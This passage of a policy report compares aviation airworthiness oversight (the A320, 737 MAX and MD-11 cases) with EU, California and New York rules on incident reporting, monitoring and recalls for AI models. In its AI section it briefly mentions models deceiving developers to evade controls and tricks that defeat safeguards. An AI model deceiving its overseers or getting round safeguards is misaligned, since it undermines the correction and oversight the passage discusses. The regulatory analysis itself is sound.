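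It also helped that nobody waited for proof of the cause. EASA and the FAA both relied on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and both described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The solar radiation explanation appears in Airbus's announcement and alert, but in neither regulator's directive. Acting on the preliminary assessment was reasonable, because the earlier software had a long record in service and going back to it cost little. But the FAA was relying on EASA, and EASA on Airbus, so their agreement added little independent evidence that Airbus had found the right fault.

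### What has come out since

More than seven months later, the public explanation had hardly changed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order on July 8, repeats the words "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's investigation was still open as of its latest account. Investigators had also sent other components from the airplane to their manufacturers and brought in the German accident bureau, which was advised by LITEF, Northrop Grumman's German subsidiary. This suggests they were also examining LITEF equipment, though the NTSB has not said what they found.

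Thales had told Reuters on the first day that the function in question depended on software outside its responsibility (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). Regulators hold Airbus responsible for correcting the fault, whichever company wrote the code, because Airbus holds the design approval.

EASA's emergency order in November had required one specific computer version, L103+, so an airline that wanted to install a newer, corrected computer would have needed special approval. The July directive that replaced it accepts any later computer that Airbus approves and that is not one of the affected ones. It also gave operators seven days to make a flight manual change that Airbus had first described in November. EASA consulted on the July directive for two weeks in April, which it had not done for the emergency order.

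The FAA's rule incorporates the European directive of November 28, 2025, by number and date, so EASA's later amendments have no effect on American airplanes until the FAA adopts them or approves an alternative.

### When authorities disagree

Annex 8 names no one to settle disagreements between the state of design and the state of registry. The state of registry can impose more on its own aircraft if it thinks the state of design has been too lenient, or less if it thinks the requirements are too strict. The FAA has a written procedure for both cases. An engineer who wants to do something different from the foreign authority must run the FAA's own risk analysis and ask that authority specifically for the data the analysis needs. An engineer who thinks the risk is too low for a US directive must take the case to the Corrective Action Review Board, unless the reason for not issuing one is administrative,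 such as a newer foreign directive that is about to replace the old one.

The procedure also covers cases where the foreign authority has not acted. FAA engineers must themselves review incidents involving foreign designs and tell the state of design about any hazard they find. If it replies that it will not act, or its action looks inadequate, they continue their own analysis. In an emergency, they must notify the other authority and start their own corrective action without waiting for a reply.

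Each country's ability to act independently is an important protection, because a country that automatically applies every directive from the state of design gets no warning if that state misses a fault or is slow to admit one. The FAA and EASA have the staff to notice such faults, but most other authorities don't. When those authorities disagree with the lead authority, they are mostly making a cautious decision with little data, as many did in 2019 when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA.

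Differences in timing are much more common than open disputes. Canada required locks on the maintenance ports of Bombardier jets by July 2025, while the published American version of the order allowed until September 2026. Two identical jets, one registered in each country, could have been under different legal duties for more than a year. An owner who moves an aircraft to another country's register must follow that country's directives, and the new authority may accept the old airworthiness certificate as evidence that the aircraft meets the standards.

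A country has less say over visiting foreign aircraft. Under Annex 8, local officials can hold a damaged foreign aircraft, but they must tell its state of registry at once, and that state decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly. This procedure deals with damage to individual aircraft, so governments that distrust a whole type close their airspace to it instead.

### What the arrangement relies on

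Few countries design large aircraft, and the scheme would be far harder to run if dozens did. A small authority can cover nearly every aircraft on its register by following the FAA, EASA and their counterparts in Canada and Brazil, each of which has decades of experience with its own manufacturers. However, an error by one of them affects every authority that follows it.

Aviation authorities handle much of their daily coordination through bilateral agreements. The FAA said it learned of the A320's unsafe condition through its agreement with EASA. Such an agreement can also let one authority rely on another's approvals. Where the A320 directive calls for instructions from the manufacturer, American airlines may use a method approved by the FAA, by EASA, or by Airbus's own design organization under its EASA approval. An authorized person at Airbus can therefore decide what counts as compliance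 with a US regulation. The FAA accepts this because it trusts EASA's supervision of Airbus and could hardly review each instruction itself in the time available.

The shared standards in ICAO's Annex 8 contain little detail. ICAO tried from 1957 to add detailed specifications, but progress was slow, mainly because a country that adopted an appreciably lower standard would have violated the annex. In 1972 ICAO's Council settled for broad objectives with non-binding guidance and left the detail to national codes. Countries that depart from a standard must notify ICAO. The close match between American and European practice is therefore due more to cooperation between the two authorities than to the international text.

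Authorities also need access to the technical documents, and Annex 8 guarantees less of it than many operators assume. In *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), a paper for ICAO's assembly, Brazil pointed out that the state of design must pass on its mandatory information but does not have to provide the manufacturer's other publications. Operators get manuals and service bulletins under commercial contracts, which are subject to the laws and politics of several countries, yet many states of registry make these documents compulsory. Brazil named no case, but it wrote the paper a few months after Western sanctions had cut Russian airlines off from Airbus and Boeing support. It asked ICAO for guidance on the boundary between mandatory information and other publications, which is hardest to draw when a directive orders operators to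 follow a bulletin.

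## How well does the regime work, and how has it failed?

Fatal airline accidents are rare. ICAO counted four on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, compared with ten in 2024, or 0.27 per million. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Directives are only one of many influences on these figures, so three well-known failures show more about how the regime works. In each, the FAA, the manufacturer or the airline already knew of the fault.

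### Accident rates

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice ICAO's figure, partly because IATA, unlike ICAO, also counts non-scheduled flights. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the UPS cargo jet that crashed at Louisville in November 2025 lists the flight as non-scheduled, so ICAO's total probably leaves out that crash, the year's clearest failure of continuing airworthiness.

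Long averages are more useful than single years because the number of fatal accidents varies a lot from year to year. IATA recorded one in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Over five-year periods, by IATA's count, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Much of the improvement may not come from aircraft design. The most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground, and IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of accidents. Over the past five years, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.14. Many of these airlines fly the same aircraft types under the same directives, so most of the gap must come from crews, maintenance, airports and national oversight. ICAO's audits gave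 countries an average score of 69 percent for safety oversight in 2025, and one of the weakest areas was resolving safety problems that authorities had already identified.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of directives or fault reporting on safety. Such a study would be hard to do because a directive applies to every aircraft of a type, which leaves no unrepaired group for comparison. Accident records are also incomplete. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 as international rules require.

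For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that 100 of the FAA's 300 or so directives a year concern airliners, and that each removes a risk of 0.02 weighted events, the level at which the FAA considers a fault unsafe. One year's directives would then prevent the equivalent of two crashes with no survivors over the remaining life of the fleets. That would be a large benefit when the world averages six fatal accidents a year. But nobody could detect it in the annual number of fatal accidents, which can go from one to eight in two years, and the calculation assumes that the FAA's risk estimates are right.

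### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

In the Southwest case, the failure came after the FAA had found the danger and issued a directive. The 2004 directive required airlines to inspect older Boeing 737s repeatedly for fatigue cracks in the fuselage, the kind of damage that had torn open the Aloha Airlines 737 in 1988. Southwest missed some of these inspections on 46 airplanes, which made 59,791 flights in violation of the directive between June 2006 and March 2007.

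Southwest discovered in March 2007 that it had missed inspections on some of its airplanes, and it reported the lapse to the FAA. It then flew the airplanes on another 1,451 flights before it finished the inspections, which found cracks in six airplanes. Those flights should have ended the airline's protection from a fine, but the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance accepted the disclosure and let the airplanes keep flying.

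Two inspectors in the same office, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. Boutris had been questioning Southwest's records of compliance with directives for years. In April 2008 both men told a House committee that their managers had obstructed them. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA on compliance was a former FAA inspector and a friend of the supervisor. The Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded that the office had become too collaborative with the airline it oversaw.

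The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million in March 2008 and settled for $7.5 million a year later. The proposed fine was about $167 per flight, a tenth of the amount per flight that the agency later sought from American Airlines over the wiring in its MD-80s. The American case arose because the FAA checked compliance across the industry after the Southwest revelations. American canceled more than 3,000 flights in April 2008 to inspect and redo the wiring.

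In 2012 Congress set up an office within the FAA to investigate safety complaints from FAA staff. It also barred airlines from using a former inspector to represent them before the agency if that person had overseen them in the previous two years. Both measures address the personal ties in the FAA office that oversaw Southwest. A determined inspector remains the main check on a careless airline, because the FAA still depends on airlines' own records to know which aircraft comply.

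### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A sensor had given a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software new to the MAX that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS activated repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

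The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7. According to FlightGlobal, the agency warned that false angle-of-attack readings could make the stabilizer push the nose down, and it ordered airlines to make pilots aware of the recovery procedure. The directive changed the flight manual but not the software, and it did not mention MCAS.

On December 3, FAA engineers completed a risk analysis using TARAM. They assumed that 4,800 MAX airplanes would eventually fly and that 1 percent of crews would fail to follow the directive's procedure. According to The Columbian, they estimated that without a further fix the fault would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet. The public learned of the analysis a year later, when a House committee released it.

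The FAA let the airplane fly while Boeing rewrote the software, and both expected the rewrite to be quick. The Corrective Action Review Board had judged that the directive and Boeing's own guidance to pilots were enough until the new software was ready. Steve Dickson, who became the FAA's head in August 2019, said the December analysis was meant to help decide how fast Boeing had to make the change. Boeing said its own calculation agreed with the FAA's and the schedule was consistent with the analysis and with established process.

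On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people aboard. China grounded the type on March 11, EASA on March 12, and Canada on March 13, a few hours before the United States. By then most of the world's MAX airplanes were already grounded. The FAA told FlightGlobal that another TARAM analysis, finished on March 12, supported its decision.

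The guideline of 0.02 crashes only determines whether the FAA must act, and it had already acted. The December figure of 15.4 crashes was about 770 times that guideline, but this does not by itself show that the decision to keep flying was reckless. The relevant limit was now the one on deaths expected before the repair, and most of the 4,800 airplanes had not been built yet, with only about 350 flying in early 2019.

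The published figures allow a rough reconstruction. If each airplane flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one per 28 million flight hours, with about 190 deaths in each. The table below gives the result for the FAA's assumption about pilots and for two less favorable ones.

| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes per flight hour | Crashes a year among 350 airplanes | Time until 3 expected deaths |
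|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | 15 days |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 | 3 days |

On the FAA's assumption about how often crews would fail, Boeing had until about April 2019 to fix the software before expected deaths reached the 2011 limit of three. The individual risk was also below every guideline, so the decision followed the method. If half of all crews had failed, the fleet would have reached the limit within days, and the individual risk would have been above 10⁻⁶, where the FAA considers urgent action.

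The other main input, the rate of sensor faults, seems fairly accurate. If a false reading led to a crash only when the crew failed to respond correctly, at the assumed rate of 1 in 100, then 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 false readings over the fleet's life, or one for every 94 airplane-years of flying. Airlines had accumulated somewhat under 300 airplane-years by March 2019, so this rate predicts about three false readings, and three are known. The first was on the Lion Air airplane the evening before it crashed, when a different crew landed safely. The match between the predicted and known numbers is not very surprising, because the FAA's engineers already knew of two of the three when they did the analysis.

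The error was in the figure for pilots, 1 in 100. Two of the three crews crashed, one of them after the FAA had issued its directive. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew had switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer by hand at the speed they were flying. The Lion Air crews had not known what they were dealing with, so their record was a poor guide to crews who had read the directive, but that is no evidence for 1 in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had arrived at the same number in another analysis by asking several FAA pilots, getting wildly different answers and picking a figure in the middle.

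The board let too much depend on a number like that. Crew failure is the last step before the crash, so if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the calculated risk is too. By trying a few other values, the board would have seen how little time there was if the guess was wrong. The choice of remedy made this worse, because a change to the manual relies entirely on the pilots.

The limit of three expected deaths was also lenient for a type that had just had a fatal crash. Even with the wrong figure for pilots, 1 in 100, the MAX fleet would have reached the one-death limit in the FAA's draft handbook in about seven weeks, around the end of December 2018. The FAA would then have had to tighten the restrictions or ground the airplane more than two months before the Ethiopian crash.

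The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once per event, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The FAA approved the redesigned airplane on November 18, 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. According to HSToday, the FAA itself checked whether the design changes met its regulations, work it often delegates to Boeing.

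### What Congress and the Inspector General changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Much of it concerns the approval of new designs. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airplane's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and report what they later learn about it. The FAA must approve each employee of a manufacturer who makes findings on the agency's behalf, and the act protects manufacturers' employees from retaliation if they report safety problems.

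For aircraft in service, the act's main effects are to require manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, to require that Congress be sent the risk findings after a fatal accident, and to have the National Academies review TARAM. Tarek Milleron, whose niece Samya Rose Stumo died in the Ethiopian crash, had pushed for the review. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the committee, so the reviewers could examine the method in general but not the decision that had led Congress to ask for the review.

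HSToday summarized the Inspector General's review of how the FAA assessed the risk after each crash. The FAA had followed its process, but the process gave engineers wide latitude, and the agency had not updated the instructions for more than a decade. The FAA had no quantified data on how pilots react when something goes wrong. Its engineers did not all follow the same guidance or receive the same training.

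The FAA agreed to all seven of the Inspector General's recommendations. The first was to document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as grounding a fleet. The FAA has no numerical threshold for a grounding, so without a record nobody can later tell why it waited. Four others were to update TARAM's data, review its risk limits, train its users and reconcile it with the Seattle office's separate manual. The FAA has since made training compulsory for board members, but the new data and limits are apparently still in draft almost eight years after the Lion Air crash.

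The FAA has meanwhile let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes, which the FAA had taken over. The FAA and Boeing began issuing them in alternating weeks in September 2025 and found similar numbers and kinds of production problems, so the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing from July 20. These certificates have little bearing on whether Boeing correctly judges design faults, which was the problem in the MD-11 case.

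### The MD-11 and the broken bearings

On November 4, 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet and the pylon that held it tore away from the wing during takeoff at Louisville, Kentucky. The airplane never rose more than about 30 feet. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, the failure began in a bearing at the rear of the pylon. Two metal lugs on the pylon hold this bearing, which connects them to the wing. Fatigue cracks had started all around a groove on the inside of the bearing's outer ring, called the race. They had grown through about 75 percent of the fracture surface before the rest gave way and the race split in two. Damage of this kind can shift the load on the lugs, and at Louisville both lugs broke.

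Boeing had known about such failures for 23 years. The sequence below comes mostly from Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), which covers the NTSB's May hearing.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An operator tells Boeing of a broken race and a bent lug | Boeing recommends replacing the parts, but investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
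| August 2007 | FedEx reports a broken race to the FAA | Boeing approves the repair, apparently without knowing that the bearing had broken |
| September 2007 | Mechanics find a broken race and a cracked lug on an airplane with 6,058 flights | Boeing's safety board decides that this is "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | Boeing sends operators a service letter recommending a redesigned bearing, without mentioning the cracked lug | UPS decides that it need not act |
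| February 2011 | Boeing updates the letter, describing four failures on three airplanes | UPS comes to the same conclusion |
| 2014 | Boeing asks to delay the first advanced inspection of the lugs and other parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260 | The FAA agrees |
| December 2022 | A race breaks on a FedEx airplane | Nobody tells Boeing or the FAA |

Boeing's safety board reasoned that a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail, that cracks in a lug hardly grew, and that one lug would hold if the other broke. If a broken bearing has no chance of leading to a crash, the calculated risk stays at zero however many bearings break, so each new report looked to Boeing like another harmless fault.

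A small doubt would have changed the result. If Boeing had expected ten more broken bearings before the fleet retired, and had given each a one in 100 chance of bringing down an airplane and killing everyone aboard, the fleet risk would have been 0.1 weighted events, five times the guideline. To stay within the guideline, Boeing had to be confident that the chance was below one in 500. It was relying on an analysis that the cracked lug from 2007 gave it reason to doubt.

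Boeing apparently left that crack out of the FAA's process. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser on operational safety, testified that the information never reached the FAA's process, and that the FAA might well have decided differently if it had. Boeing no longer has its 2002 analysis, and a senior manager could not explain why his predecessors had reported some failures to the FAA and not others. He said that all of them would be reportable today.

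Older knowledge had also been lost. McDonnell Douglas, which merged with Boeing in 1997, based the MD-11 on the DC-10. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, as saying that McDonnell Douglas had called failure of this bearing race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin, a year after a DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago. In its 2011 letter, Boeing classified the same kind of failure as no danger to flight.

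The letter also recommended the redesigned bearing but did not forbid mechanics from installing the old design again. WTOP News' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026) reports that Boeing added a check for shifted bearing races to the maintenance manual, but not to the FAA-approved schedule that would have required it. UPS said it had relied on Boeing's statements that safety was not at stake and that existing inspections were enough. The contractor that maintained the airplane said UPS had told it to look only for corrosion. Guzzetti thought Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the contractor all had some part in the failure.

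The longer interval that the FAA approved in 2014 may have mattered most. The airplane that crashed had made about 21,000 flights. Under the original threshold of 19,900, mechanics would already have had to examine the lugs with methods that can find cracks the eye cannot see. Under the new one, the inspection was not due for another 8,000 flights. Boeing had supported the change with a calculation of fatigue life, and the FAA accepted it although mechanics had found a cracked lug on an airplane with less than a third as many flights as the original threshold. The FAA may never have received that evidence, in which case it could not have considered it.

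Within days of the accident, the FAA sent operators an emergency directive that prohibited further flight until they had inspected the airplanes and corrected any faults by a method the agency approved. It soon replaced this order with a second directive. UPS found that bearing races had shifted out of place on three of its 26 remaining MD-11s (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). A rate of more than one in ten suggests that the general inspections Boeing had called sufficient were missing broken bearings.

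UPS retired the MD-11. The office of Rep. McGarvey, who represents Louisville, published a letter in April 2026 arguing that the FAA should ground the aircraft permanently. In May the FAA approved a Boeing plan that requires new bearings and more frequent inspections. FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reported that FedEx resumed commercial MD-11 flights that month. Nearly two months later, AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* (2026) reported that four of the company's MD-11s were flying and that it had retired five others. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its final report may not appear until early 2027.

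### Dependence on the manufacturer's data

The MAX and MD-11 cases support a common criticism of the regime, that the regulator judges faults from the manufacturer's point of view. In both cases, the manufacturer reached a reassuring conclusion and the FAA largely agreed. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who designed a part to be safe tend to believe that it is.

The usual defense of relying on manufacturers is that nobody else has the data. Boeing knows the loads each part must carry and how it behaved in tests, and it hears from airlines all over the world. An FAA manager told the NTSB that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 reports a year under their agreement on operational safety. About half are potential safety issues, or roughly eight every working day, and 50 to 100 lead to directives. The FAA would need a much larger staff to investigate them all from scratch,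 and it would still have to ask Boeing for the drawings. The A320 software order also shows the advantage of relying on the manufacturer, since Airbus found the weakness within a month and regulators acted the same day.

But Boeing did not have all the data on the MD-11. The NTSB found ten bearing failures before the one that caused the crash, the first in 2002. Airlines or their contractors had reported five only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, and two to both. Together, Boeing and the FAA could have known of nine of the ten, but nobody had compared their lists.

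Pooling reports would cost less than duplicating the manufacturer's engineering, and it would partly answer the criticism. In 2022 the National Academies recommended that the FAA make agreements with manufacturers, suppliers and airlines that specify what data each must collect for TARAM. Reporting requirements have also changed since 2007. Boeing put two bearing failures into a single case, as its agreement with the FAA then allowed. It would now have to open a case for each, and several cases on one part could prompt the FAA to review that part.

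Boeing believed that the second lug would hold. An engineer with no stake in the answer needed to ask what that belief was based on, because more data would not have corrected it. The FAA's procedure provides for independent review mainly for cases headed to the board, and Boeing had already judged the bearing harmless. The FAA could check such judgments effectively by reworking the analysis in a sample of the cases that manufacturers close each year, starting with those where the same part keeps failing. With about 2,000 potential safety issues a year from Boeing, a sample of one in 50 would mean 40 cases.

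The FAA could also review its own past decisions. The National Academies pointed to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which assesses its reactor oversight every year, publishes the results and has outside bodies evaluate it. They found no documented review of this kind for the FAA's decisions on aircraft in service. If the FAA had regularly reviewed faults that it or a manufacturer had called harmless, it would have had 18 years to get to the cracked lug of 2007.

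## What duties and powers already apply to AI models in service?

Aviation regulators collect fault reports, monitor the fleet, decide whether a fault is dangerous and order a correction. The European Union has AI rules on all four functions. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, and by early December it appeared to have used only its mildest power, to demand information. California requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state's AI safety law allows an official to order a change to a released model.

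The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have a transition period, according to an October 2026 report by Arab48, an Arabic news site. An older model can therefore have many users before the duties apply to it. An aircraft manufacturer's duty to report faults has no such gap. Boeing must still report MD-11 faults to the FAA, decades after production ended. Releasing a model under an open license does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties.

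### Reporting

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities (quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal). The Act gives no number of days.

The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission (2025) published. A developer that signs the Code must send its first report within a period that depends on the harm:

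- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that.

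Aircraft manufacturers have 24 hours to report in the United States and 72 in Europe. AI developers' ten days start only after they have connected a death to a chatbot, so the longer period isn't justified even if they need more time to make that connection than an airline needs to connect smoke to an engine. The first report may also leave out facts that the developer does not yet have, as long as it notes the gaps.

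The larger difference is what triggers a report. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about a defect that could cause a fire, even if no fire has occurred. The Code's deadlines apply only once harm has occurred. Its incident reports include near misses, defined as situations that could have become serious incidents but did not, only as patterns connected to an actual incident. If a developer finds a simple trick that defeats its model's safeguards, and nobody has yet used it to do harm, no incident deadline applies. The developer may have to update the risk report it files with the AI Office for each model, but that process is slower.

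A developer may also add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. Combining incidents can hide a pattern from the regulator. Boeing once combined two MD-11 bearing failures in this way.

The Code is voluntary, as the Georgetown University research center CSET has noted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. A developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and would have to argue what "undue delay" means in its case.

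Deployers have fewer duties than airlines do. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires incident reports from providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) described early detection of risks as one purpose of the article. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidance does not cover the separate duty of frontier developers under Article 55. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the National Law Review reported that it postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that finds a fault in a model it has built into its product can report it through a channel that the AI Office has opened for such companies, but no rule comparable to the airlines' 96-hour rule requires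 it to do so.

In the United States, the only such duties are in state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the statute's text as reproduced by CounselStack.

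The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. Theft of model parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury. A "catastrophic" risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Even if no harm has occurred, a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Of the duties in American AI law, this one is closest to aviation's duty to report a defect before it hurts anyone.

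The public will see little of these reports. The bill exempts them from California's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley Austin. The Office of Emergency Services will release only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. By contrast, anyone can search the FAA's database of service difficulty reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large AI developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Europe sets the same deadline for aircraft manufacturers.

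### Monitoring

Mechanics, pilots and flight recorders independently produce data about an aircraft fleet, and the manufacturer controls only some of it. When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, the developer holds nearly all of the data.

The Code requires developers to gather information about a model's capabilities and effects for as long as they offer it. It does not require any particular method but suggests several, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of known malware and public forums, and log analysis that protects privacy. Developers that put their own model into a product must monitor it there too.

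Signatories must also give enough independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to the matching version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. An airline mechanic who finds a crack has no comparable right to publish, so on this point AI practice in Europe is more open than aviation.

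The AI Office receives no continuous data from developers. It can request documents, it has tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a scientific panel of 60 experts can send it a formal alert about a model. Through these sources, it will learn of a fault if someone notices and reports it. FAA inspectors, despite their weaknesses, can also go into a hangar and look for faults themselves.

California's approach is narrower. Every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Those models may be more capable than any the public can use, but the summaries contain little about how released models behave.

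### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

Under the Code, the developer is the first to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Each signatory defines levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains why a model below a given level is acceptable. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may express the result in a word such as "moderate" or "critical". It may keep offering the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If not, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again before it proceeds.

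The FAA also relies on the manufacturer's data, but it compares the result with its own limits, such as 0.02 weighted events for a fleet. No regulator has set a comparable limit for AI models. Two developers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models and both comply with the Code, as long as each justified its own criteria and followed them.

The Code is better than the FAA's procedure in two respects. It requires a safety margin that accounts for weak tests and for safeguards that people may get around, whereas the FAA tells its engineers to leave margins out. It also requires developers to tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their argument for safety would no longer hold. If the FAA had required this of Boeing, the company would have had to write down that the 737 MAX was safe to fly only if nearly all crews responded correctly to a false sensor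 reading.

According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the board of national representatives, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

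The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to require a developer to provide access to the model's parameters, the source code and the servers that run the model, with every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run. Boeing, by contrast, can decide whether to give the FAA more than the rules require. On paper, the AI Office is better placed than the FAA to check a company's reassurances.

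Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff when the Act's enforcement powers took effect. That might be enough for the handful of companies that train frontier models, if the staff did little else.

### Ordering a correction

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the second request depends on an evaluation, which must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission could apparently request a recall without having tested the model, though it would have to defend that choice as necessary and appropriate.

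The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

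The AI Office may talk to the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers during these talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Similarly, in aviation the manufacturer usually proposes a repair and the FAA makes it compulsory.

The July 2026 implementing regulation contains the nearest thing to an emergency airworthiness directive. The Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and can keep a model off the market. The order must rest on an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act. The FAA needs no such finding, because an airplane can be unsafe even if its maker broke no rule. This difference may matter little in practice, because the Act already requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and a dangerous model is some evidence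 that they have not. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself this power, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures.

An airworthiness directive applies to every operator of the aircraft it covers, while Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies only to a model's developer. If the Commission requested a recall, companies that had built the model into their products would not have to stop using it unless the developer cut them off or another rule applied. Each flight in breach of a directive is a separate violation, but fines under the AI Act do not accumulate with use. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not provide for them.

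Since December 2, 2026, nobody in the EU may sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. This is a permanent ban on a kind of product, and it does not help with a fault that appears in a model with many legitimate uses.

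In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials order changes to a released model. Brookings notes that California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for failures such as not reporting an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can show that a developer does not follow its own procedures, but the developer still decides what to do with the model. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, but it did so through settlements under consumer protection law, which offers no general way to correct a dangerous model.

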